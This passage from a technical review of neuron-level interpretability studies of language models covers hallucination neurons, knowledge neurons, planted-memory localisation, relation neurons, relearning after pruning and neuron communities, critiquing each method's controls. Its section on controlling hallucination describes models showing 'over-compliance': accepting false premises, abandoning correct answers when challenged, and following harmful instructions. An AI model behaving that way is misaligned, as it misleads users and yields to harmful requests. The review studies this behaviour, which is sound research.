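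The selected neurons were much less stable than the predictions. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled training data, the average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Independent selections on trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but those on biomedicine and web searches shared none.

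The L1 penalty probably explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. Weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) give identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty of 2. The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so it favours splitting the weight evenly. With L1, a trivial difference between the neurons in the training sample can determine which one the researcher calls a hallucination neuron.

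Cavus and colleagues found signs of this. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they took the same number of top neurons under an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of each selected set was among them. The correlation result would be more convincing with a comparison to random neurons, because many neurons may have a close match among 348,160 candidates. The low overlap between resampled selections doesn't have this problem.

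In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used random neurons to show how widely information about hallucination is spread. They found the layer that best predicted hallucination on medical questions in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Selected neurons from this layer did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 neurons the two did equally well. Classifiers using 500 random neurons had AUROCs between 0.763 and 0.859, higher than those of classifiers that used the whole layer.

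Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each neuron's average activation differs between hallucinated and correct answers by a tenth of its standard deviation. One such neuron has an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. If the neurons' noise were independent, summing the activations of 300 of them would raise the AUROC to about 0.89. Real neurons share much of their noise, but the calculation shows why a classifier can work well even if none of its neurons is a hallucination neuron.

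This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that selected neurons outperform random ones. They selected only about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which is within the range where Vankadaru and colleagues also found that selection helps. The selected neurons are unusually good individual predictors, but the model also carries the information elsewhere.

### Whether they control hallucination

Neurons that predict hallucination well may still have no effect on the model's output. Gao and colleagues tested for an effect by multiplying the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. In these tests they measured "over-compliance" rather than how often the models hallucinated. Over-compliance includes accepting a false premise, dropping a correct answer when challenged, and following a harmful instruction. They argue that hallucination is also a form of over-compliance, since a model that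 lacks the answer gives one anyway because the user expects it.

Over-compliance generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. But Gao and colleagues describe no control in which they scaled random neurons. Tripling the activations of any group of neurons might damage a model, and a damaged model might also abandon correct answers or miss false premises. Two later studies included random controls and measured errors more directly:

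| Study | Neurons set to zero in | Measure | Change with selected neurons | Change with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | three models, six tasks | hallucination rate | +0.2 points | about 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | accuracy | −2.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Cavus and colleagues | MedGemma 4B, biomedicine | accuracy | −0.9 points | +1.8 points |

Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect at any scaling factor, including a threefold amplification. Cavus and colleagues say their results confirm that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compared the suppressed model with the unmodified one, not with the random control. On trivia, suppressing random neurons produced more than half of the drop.

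Accuracy fell in both models, which also casts some doubt on the original claim. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, or at least not lowered it. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so false answers could have turned into refusals without improving the score. But the score would fall only if some correct answers also became refusals or errors. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the intervention had damaged the models more generally.

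Vankadaru and colleagues steered activations in 16 model-dataset combinations but couldn't reliably reduce hallucination. Intervening on the neurons that best predicted hallucination was not meaningfully better than intervening on random ones. The evidence therefore supports the claim that small sets of neurons can be used to detect hallucination on similar questions, but not that they cause it. Over-compliance could still depend on these neurons, since none of the later studies repeated the over-compliance tests with a random control.

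### Masking part of a neuron's range

Even when a network uses a neuron for the target concept, polysemanticity limits what researchers can learn by removing it. If a neuron responds to both sports and business news, setting it to zero may impair the network's handling of both. The researcher then can't remove the first concept without affecting the second, and may mistake the effect on the second for evidence that the two are related.

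Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose removing only part of a neuron's activity. They found that a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve and that different concepts often have different averages. Their method, NeuronLens, calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the neuron's activation on the target concept and changes only activations close to that mean:

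$$h' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mu - 2.5\sigma \le h \le \mu + 2.5\sigma \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a neuron's activations on the target concept follow a bell curve, this range covers 98.8% of them. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on sports news and 2 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. Masking the sports range sets values between 4 and 6 to zero and leaves nearly all business values unchanged, because they lie between 1 and 3. If the business average were 4, its range would run from 3 to 5, and the mask would set about half of the business activations to zero.

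Haider and colleagues applied the method to coordinates of the hidden state near the output rather than to MLP neurons. They masked the 50% of coordinates with the largest activations on the target class in GPT-2, and the top 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target class and on the other classes.

| Model and task | Whole neurons: target | Whole neurons: others | Range only: target | Range only: others |
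|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, 14 encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 4 news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 14 encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Range masking removed the target class almost as thoroughly as masking whole neurons, and it did less damage to the other classes and to general language ability. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Masking whole neurons for a news topic raised Llama's perplexity from 7.0 to 12.8, while masking ranges raised it to 8.0. But the other topics lost 48 or 66 points, so the removal was far from clean, which suggests that the ranges in Llama overlap considerably.

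These results are also weak evidence about where a concept is located, because the mask changes with the input. On text about the target class, nearly every selected coordinate falls within its range and is set to zero, while fewer are on other text. The mask would therefore reduce accuracy more on the target class even if the selected coordinates were no more important to that class than the rest. In GPT-2, accuracy on the other classes stayed relatively stable even when the mask covered every coordinate in the layer, so much of the method's precision seems to come from the ranges and not from the choice of neurons. Applying the same kind of range mask to an equal number of random coordinates would show how much the choice of neurons adds.

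## Knowledge neurons and tests of where facts are stored

The neurons in the last section carried information about broad properties, such as a text's language or whether an answer was false. A few neurons might also hold a single fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. If so, an editor could correct or delete the fact by changing only those neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text.

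### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues described each fact by a subject, a relation and an object, and had BERT fill in the object, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, averaging between eight and nine phrasings per relation. For each phrasing, they scored all 36,864 MLP neurons with integrated gradients, the method that Khakzar and colleagues used on VGG-16.

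If only neuron *i* changes along the path, from zero to its activation *aᵢ*, the score is

$$a_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha a_i)\, d\alpha = P(a_i) - P(0)$$

where *P(z)* is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is *z*. This is exactly the effect of setting that neuron alone to zero, so the score would miss two redundant neurons. The paper writes the formula this way, but the search took only 13.3 seconds per fact with nine phrasings. Changing one neuron at a time, in the paper's 20 steps, would need about 6.6 million runs of BERT. Dai and colleagues presumably scaled whole layers at once, which shares the credit between redundant neurons.

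They then compared neurons across phrasings of the same fact, to remove those that respond to a particular word or to grammar rather than to the fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred in more than 70% of the phrasings. They adjusted the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons for the relation was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore largely a product of the procedure, not evidence that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

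On average, setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% of its value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. A probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28 or rise to about 0.52. As a control, Dai and colleagues used the same procedure but selected neurons by activation instead of attribution score. Zeroing or doubling those neurons changed the probability by less than 1.5%. The knowledge neurons clearly influence the answer, but they are far from necessary, since most of the probability remains when they are set to zero.

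The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 for the control. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons probably respond to the relation rather than the individual fact.

On sentences from the web that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, the neurons' average activation was 0.485. It was close to zero on other sentences about the subject and on random text, whereas the control neurons averaged above 2.2 on all three. A search that discarded inactive neurons could therefore easily lose the knowledge neurons. (Some of the paper's example values are as low as −0.59, which BERT's GELU function can't output, so these figures may be sums from before the nonlinearity.)

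Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each selected neuron's outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, and never did when they edited random neurons. But this edit writes the new answer into the neuron, so any neuron that fires strongly on the prompt might produce the same effect. Random neurons that are just as active on the prompt would have been a fairer control.

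To erase a whole relation, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* removed the 20 neurons identified most often across its facts. For places of work, BERT's perplexity on the answers rose from 58 to 140, while its perplexity on other relations rose by 10.1%. For birthplaces, perplexity doubled from 1,450 to 2,996 and hardly changed on other relations. The birthplace removal had less effect on other relations, but BERT had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase. A perplexity of 1,450 means that it typically gave the right birthplace a probability of about one in 1,450.

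### The same search applied to grammar

A few neurons may influence an answer without storing a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on a rule of grammar, the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They tested 283 determiner-noun pairs in BERT, each in 1,000 sentences.

The search found two neurons. One appeared in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the other in every pair with "these" or "those". Neither appeared in pairs with the opposite grammatical number. As before, the procedure adjusted a threshold until it returned between two and five neurons. But Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts, which needs no threshold. The similarities for grammar and facts fell in the same range. The neurons for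 both were in the top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" and "two" less likely, although the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

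Ablating the neurons seldom changed which form BERT preferred. Accuracy on the test sentences fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three similar tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a middle MLP block instead of individual neurons. It produced the intended answer in more than 96% of cases, but the changes didn't carry over well to equivalent statements. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa" with "is the capital of Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain.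 They argue that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because someone who knows a fact should recognise it when it is reworded or reversed.

The small effects are good evidence against the claim that a handful of neurons holds a fact. They don't show that the fact is stored outside the MLP blocks, since other MLP neurons could hold the rest of it. Edits might fail in reverse because the model stores "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that editing one leaves the other intact. Whether such a model has knowledge depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined. In 2026, Cavus and colleagues still listed it as disputed whether these interventions localise knowledge or work through more diffuse mechanisms.

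### Planting information in chosen neurons

A successful edit is weak evidence that a search found the right neurons, because nobody knows where the fact was stored to begin with. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by planting the information themselves. They took 156 sentences that were not in their models' training data, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model could reproduce the sentence. Then they tested how well five methods could find those neurons.

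Three of the methods score neurons individually:

- Zero-out removes each neuron in turn and measures how much worse the model recites the text.
- Integrated gradients is the score that Dai and colleagues used.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector.

Each of the other two methods learns a single mask over all neurons, training it to preserve the text while keeping few neurons. Slimming uses an L1 penalty, and its mask entries often end up between 0 and 1. Hard Concrete, the method from the LSTM search, pushes its entries towards exactly 0 or 1.

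In a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, could reproduce 105 of them, including poems, software licences, addresses and the digits of pi. For each passage, they set the neurons that each method selected to zero, then measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still got right and how well it reproduced the other passages.

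The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The researchers planted a sentence in 0.1% of the neurons, and the first two columns of figures show recall, the share of those neurons that each method found when it selected 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the bottom one, about 1,500 in all.

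| Method | Planted neurons found, selecting 0.1% | Planted neurons found, selecting 0.5% | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 68.0% | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 69.5% | −57.8 | −6.4 |
| Zero-out | 14.3% | 31.9% | −46.1 | −4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.7% | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Activations | 7.5% | 30.6% | −29.5 | −4.7 |
| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

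Every method did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best. But even with Hard Concrete, more than half of the selected neurons were wrong when it chose exactly as many as the researchers had planted. With integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge-neuron claim, 86% were wrong. Integrated gradients did much better in the smallest model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, where it found 53.5% of the planted neurons and Hard Concrete found 56.4%.

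Recall probably understates how good the methods are because, as Chang and colleagues point out, the model may not need all the weights they trained. If a neuron barely activates on the sentence, training would hardly change its outgoing weights, as in the backdoored networks. The neuron would still count as part of the right answer, although it stores almost none of the sentence.

Planted information may also be unusual because its neurons are a random sample from all layers, whereas ordinary training can use whichever neurons suit the text. The second benchmark avoids this problem. According to Chang and colleagues, both benchmarks rank the five methods in the same order, but there are exceptions. In the two Pythia models they tested, activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did whenever the researchers used 0.1% of the neurons.

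Zero-out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron alone, yet the masks selected sets that did more damage when removed. Single removals therefore don't reliably predict the effect of removing many neurons together. The masks could also rely on neurons that the intact model doesn't use, as the pruning searches did in VGG-16. But Chang and colleagues removed the selected neurons from the intact model, and the large drops that followed mean that the model used many of them, though perhaps not all.

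### Damage to other memorised text

The side effects were worse in Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, which had 505 memorised passages. Removing 0.5% of its neurons (about 2,500), chosen with Hard Concrete, lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 points and on the others by 14.7. Choosing the neurons with integrated gradients instead led to drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points.

Integrated gradients looks more precise here mainly because it removes less of the target passage. When Hard Concrete selected only 0.1% of the neurons, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on other passages, close to the result for integrated gradients with five times as many neurons. In the same comparison on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, integrated gradients was more precise. The two methods did similar damage to the target, but accuracy on other passages fell by 2.1 points with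 integrated gradients and 3.7 points with Hard Concrete.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for neurons that respond to both images and text. The earlier method that best preserved other knowledge was less effective at suppressing the target.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one address also damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method can't separate related passages, or the model uses some of the same neurons for them, in which case no method could delete one passage without harming the others. Chang and colleagues leave this open.

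They also found that memorised text depends on many layers. In GPT-2 XL, they used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to remove, either from a single layer or spread across 47 layers. Spreading the removals out erased much more of the target text. The only exception was the bottom layer, where removing neurons damaged all of the memorised text.

None of this directly tests neurons for facts. Reciting a passage requires the same words in the same order, whereas a fact can be phrased in many ways, and Dai and colleagues varied the phrasing to remove neurons tied to the wording. But because the right neurons are known for the planted sentences, those tests do show how often integrated gradients can pick the wrong ones.

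### Neurons for a relation

The facts that Dai and colleagues studied had neurons in common, which suggests that a model might represent the relation "is the capital of" separately from Ireland and Dublin. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to a relation in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. They chose 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, with more than 300 facts each, and held back 50 facts per relation for testing.

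From the remaining facts, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly. They averaged each neuron's output over the words of a question and measured how well this average separated questions about one relation from questions about the others. The 3,000 neurons that separated them best became that relation's set. Their "neurons" include the outputs of all three weight matrices in each MLP block, not only the hidden coordinates defined earlier. The smaller model therefore has 835,584 neurons, and 3,000 is about 0.36% of them.

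Liu and colleagues set these 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on the held-out questions, which shared no subjects with the questions used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell notably for most relations. As a control, they zeroed 3,000 random neurons, which made little difference on average over ten draws.

Liu and colleagues argue that the neurons must respond to the relation itself, because it is all that the two groups of questions have in common. But the questions also share wording, because the researchers generated them from templates. A neuron that responds to the phrase "The CEO of" would pass the test just as well as one that represents the relation. The researchers report that some of the neurons also matter for the same relation in other languages, which makes it less likely that those neurons respond only to the wording.

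Without the 3,000 neurons, the models could still answer some questions about every relation, except that the larger model's accuracy on the country of a landmark fell to zero. Accuracy on a relation fell further when Liu and colleagues removed more neurons. They call this cumulativity and conclude that different facts with the same relation depend on different parts of a large group of neurons. How easily the model lost a fact also seemed related to how often the fact appeared in its training data.

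Removing thousands more neurons could damage the model as a whole, so it is important to check the effect on other relations. Liu and colleagues found clear damage to other relations only when they removed around 3,000 or 10,000 neurons. The further losses within a relation at smaller numbers are therefore better evidence that its knowledge is spread out.

The sets weren't exclusive either. The sets for a person's occupation and position in a sport shared 297 of their 3,000 neurons in the smaller model, where random sets would share about 11. Removing the neurons for a person's sport damaged answers about their position, but removing the neurons for position didn't damage answers about the sport, perhaps because the model has to work out the sport first. Sometimes removing one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another. With 50 questions per relation, a single answer changes accuracy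 by two points, so small improvements may be noise.

### Relearning a concept after pruning

Further training could bring a concept back even if researchers removed every neuron that carries it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this with the concept of a place name in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They first trained GPT-2 and two smaller models, DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

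They ranked every neuron by how much its average activation on place names differed from its average on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the original task. Removing half of a model's neurons, rather than four, would damage much more than one concept.

| Stage | DistilBERT, top half removed | DistilGPT2, top half removed | DistilGPT2, random half removed |
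|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The figures are F1 scores for all kinds of name, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. That is fast, but the model had originally learned the task in three epochs, and the retraining used labelled place names. The result shows that a model can relearn the concept after pruning, but it is weaker evidence that the model kept some hidden trace of the concept.

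In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did much more damage than removing the supposed concept neurons. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons are unlikely to carry coherent concepts, but that is a reason to expect less damage. The ranking evidently didn't find the neurons that mattered most to DistilGPT2. It may have worked better in DistilBERT, but the random control comes only from DistilGPT2.

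During retraining, the concept moved from later layers towards earlier ones. After random pruning, the early and middle layers gained far fewer neurons that distinguished place names, so the shift isn't just a general effect of retraining a damaged model. Lo and colleagues also tracked the pruned neurons, whose weights restarted from zero, so some of the recovery may have come from those neurons relearning their old role rather than from other neurons taking it over.

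Lo and colleagues tested whether the new carriers had been primed for the concept by comparing the five words that best characterised each neuron's activity before pruning with the five that best characterised it after retraining. They averaged the word vectors in each set and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the two averages as a meaningful relationship. Neurons that came to carry place names had often responded to similar concepts before pruning, and many responded to a mixture of the old and new concepts after retraining.

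Lo and colleagues present this priming as a finding in their abstract, but elsewhere they say only that the neurons "may have been primed". The evidence supports the more cautious wording. The pruning removed the top half of a ranking, so the neurons just below the cut already distinguished place names to some extent and were likely to rank highly afterwards even if they changed little. A neuron that kept responding to exactly the same words would also have a similarity of 1 without having learned anything. To distinguish priming from these effects, researchers would need to compare neurons that responded equally weakly to place names before pruning and check whether those with related concepts gained more during retraining.

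## Neuron groups found without a chosen concept in Llama-3.1-8B

The searches described so far all began with something the researchers had chosen, such as a class of pictures, a trigger phrase or a fact. Researchers can also first look for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, then work out what each group does. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each containing 14,336 MLP neurons.

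Such a search can only succeed if some of the model's behaviours depend on few neurons. Many researchers who traced circuits in language models assumed they don't, because single neurons are often polysemantic, so they used sparse autoencoders instead.

### Subject-verb agreement with a few hundred neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that assumption on the same model. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ in grammatical number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns. Then, on 40 new pairs, they left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged and held the other MLP neurons at their mean activations.

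They report two figures for each circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the verb preference that the circuit preserves. If the score difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron held at its mean, a circuit that gives 4.8 has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. Completeness is the same fraction after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, so a difference of 1.2 gives a completeness of 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which makes it both sufficient and necessary.

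Neurons did worse than autoencoder features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of its hidden coordinates, which are what this report calls neurons. Switching to the hidden coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to align with those coordinates.

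They also replaced integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep networks, with a score called RelP that takes one. For a pair of inputs *x* and *x′*, the score of neuron *i* is

$$\text{score}_i = \big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial h_i}$$

where *m* is the difference between the verb scores, and "frozen" means that the gradient treats nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input *z* by *σ(z)*, so RelP calculates *σ(z)* once and holds it fixed. It does the same with the attention weights and with the factor that normalises the residual stream.

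The capped dog score from the VGG-16 section shows why this can help. The cap reduces the sum of neurons A and B from 2 to 1, which is the same as multiplying it by ½. Their ordinary gradients are zero, but holding the factor of ½ fixed gives each neuron a score of ½, the same score that integrated gradients gives.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to the product.

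With RelP, around 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect at around 200. Neurons did about as well as autoencoder features in circuits of the same size, although the autoencoder circuits could also include the approximation error as an extra unit. Using neurons directly introduces no such error. The results were similar in two Gemma models.

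Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two word positions as two neurons, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. But the attention layers apparently stayed intact, and the connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues used the same method to look for intermediate steps in an answer. They gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then identifying its capital as Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already found these steps in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

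For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of them by hand, using automatically written descriptions of what activates each neuron, and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one cluster at a time by a factor between −4 and 4.

Changing any cluster except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if these neurons carry the intermediate step. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers picked the neurons by their descriptions and showed the result for one chosen factor per cluster.

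They tested one neuron from the "say a capital" cluster on all 50 questions. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone, by factors between 0 and 2, could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Unlike the learned replacement values in the LSTM search, scaling can't activate a silent neuron, because any multiple of zero is zero.

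### Neurons that repeatedly matter together

Shilov and colleagues' search has three steps. The first scores the neurons on each of about ten million passages, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. The score is activation times gradient at the passage's last position, where the gradient is that of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the last two, where influence was spread over more neurons. This left 150 neurons per passage out of the 430,080 in those layers.

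To check the score, they tried it on four kinds of arithmetic question. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found there by a different method.

The researchers did choose some of the passages with particular concepts in mind. They added about 500,000 that targeted behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, including foreign grammar and computer code.

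The second step counts how often two neurons both make the top five of their layers on the same passage. Raw counts would mostly pick out neurons that often make the top five, so Shilov and colleagues measured how far each count was above chance. For example, two independent neurons that each appear on 100,000 of ten million passages would coincide about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 is more than nine standard deviations above that, and a count of 1,100 is about three. The researchers connected two neurons that coincided at least five times if the count was at least eight standard deviations above chance. They used the number of standard deviations above chance as the connection's weight.

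The third step divides the resulting graph into groups, which the paper calls communities. The Leiden algorithm looks for the division with the highest score, which is the total connection weight inside groups minus a penalty *γ* for every pair of neurons in the same group. For example, suppose neuron Y has connections of weight 300 to both X and Z, which aren't connected to each other. At *γ* = 128, the three together score 600 − 3 × 128 = 216 and a pair scores 172, so the algorithm keeps all three together. At *γ* = 256, the three score −168 and a pair scores 44, so it groups Y with only X or Z, even if Y works with both.

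Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with six values of *γ* from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five in their layer on more than 20% of passages.

### Three tests on new passages

Two neurons can matter on the same passages without doing anything together. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on another ten million passages by setting neurons to zero at the last position and measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions. A community *C* explains a passage within a set of layers *S* if it meets three conditions:

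$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{-C}) \ge 0.7, \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{-S}) \ge 0.7, \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{C|S}) \le 0.2$$

Here *p* is the original distribution over next tokens, and *p*⁻ᶜ is the distribution after removing the community's neurons in those layers. For *p*⁻ˢ, the researchers removed all MLP neurons in the layers except the always-on ones, and for the last distribution they kept the community's neurons as well. If a token originally had a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that its probability has fallen to 50%, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to 82%.

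The first condition tests whether the community is necessary, and the last tests whether it is sufficient within those layers. The middle condition excludes cases where the layers contribute nothing to the prediction, because any group of neurons in them would then count as sufficient.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%. Of the 20,339 passages on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

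Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 passages ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They tested six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are always on.

| Set to zero in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
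| everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| everything except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability was 0.57 before any removal. Removing six random neurons instead barely changed most predictions. So on most of these passages, the six neurons are necessary and close to sufficient within their layers, although the other 26 layers and all the attention heads were working normally.

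Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the others in their layers. The other neurons may promote words like "crucial", which fit the sentence but can't follow "an", and the six may normally outweigh that effect. Removing the six barely changed a few predictions, such as "example" after "to give you an", presumably because the rest of the model can complete the phrase without them.

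To find out how each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers took 100 passages on which the group had passed and tested all 64 subsets of it. For each test, they kept the subset and the always-on neurons and set all other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero.

| Members kept, named by layer | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
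| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing, as with the redundant neurons A and B in the first section.

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Neurons can produce such a pattern without compensating for one another. Suppose the model scores words starting with a vowel 3 points below other words, and each of six neurons adds 2 points to them. With all six, vowel words lead by 9 points and have a probability of 99.99%. Removing one neuron lowers this to 99.9% and removing three lowers it to 95%, but removing five lowers it to 27%. Each removal subtracts the same 2 points, but the probability falls only slightly until several neurons are gone. Recording the scores as well as the KL divergence would show whether the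 real neurons' effects simply add up or whether some neurons compensate when others are removed.

Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies text from earlier in the passage, removing a single neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the communities do and how much they explain

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify the 5,281 communities that explained at least ten new passages at *γ* = 256. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and 20% adjust the probability of a particular word, often by lowering it. For example, removing one pair of neurons in layer 29 raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. Only 3% of the communities concern grammar, but they account for 15% of the passages that the classified communities explain. The researchers warn that some labels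 may be wrong or too broad.

Most of these communities control which word comes next and have little to do with concepts like "dog" or "French", partly because the method scores neurons by their influence on the next token. But 9% promote words from a particular topic, such as football or abstract algebra, and a few do arithmetic. Removing a group of 42 neurons changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43.

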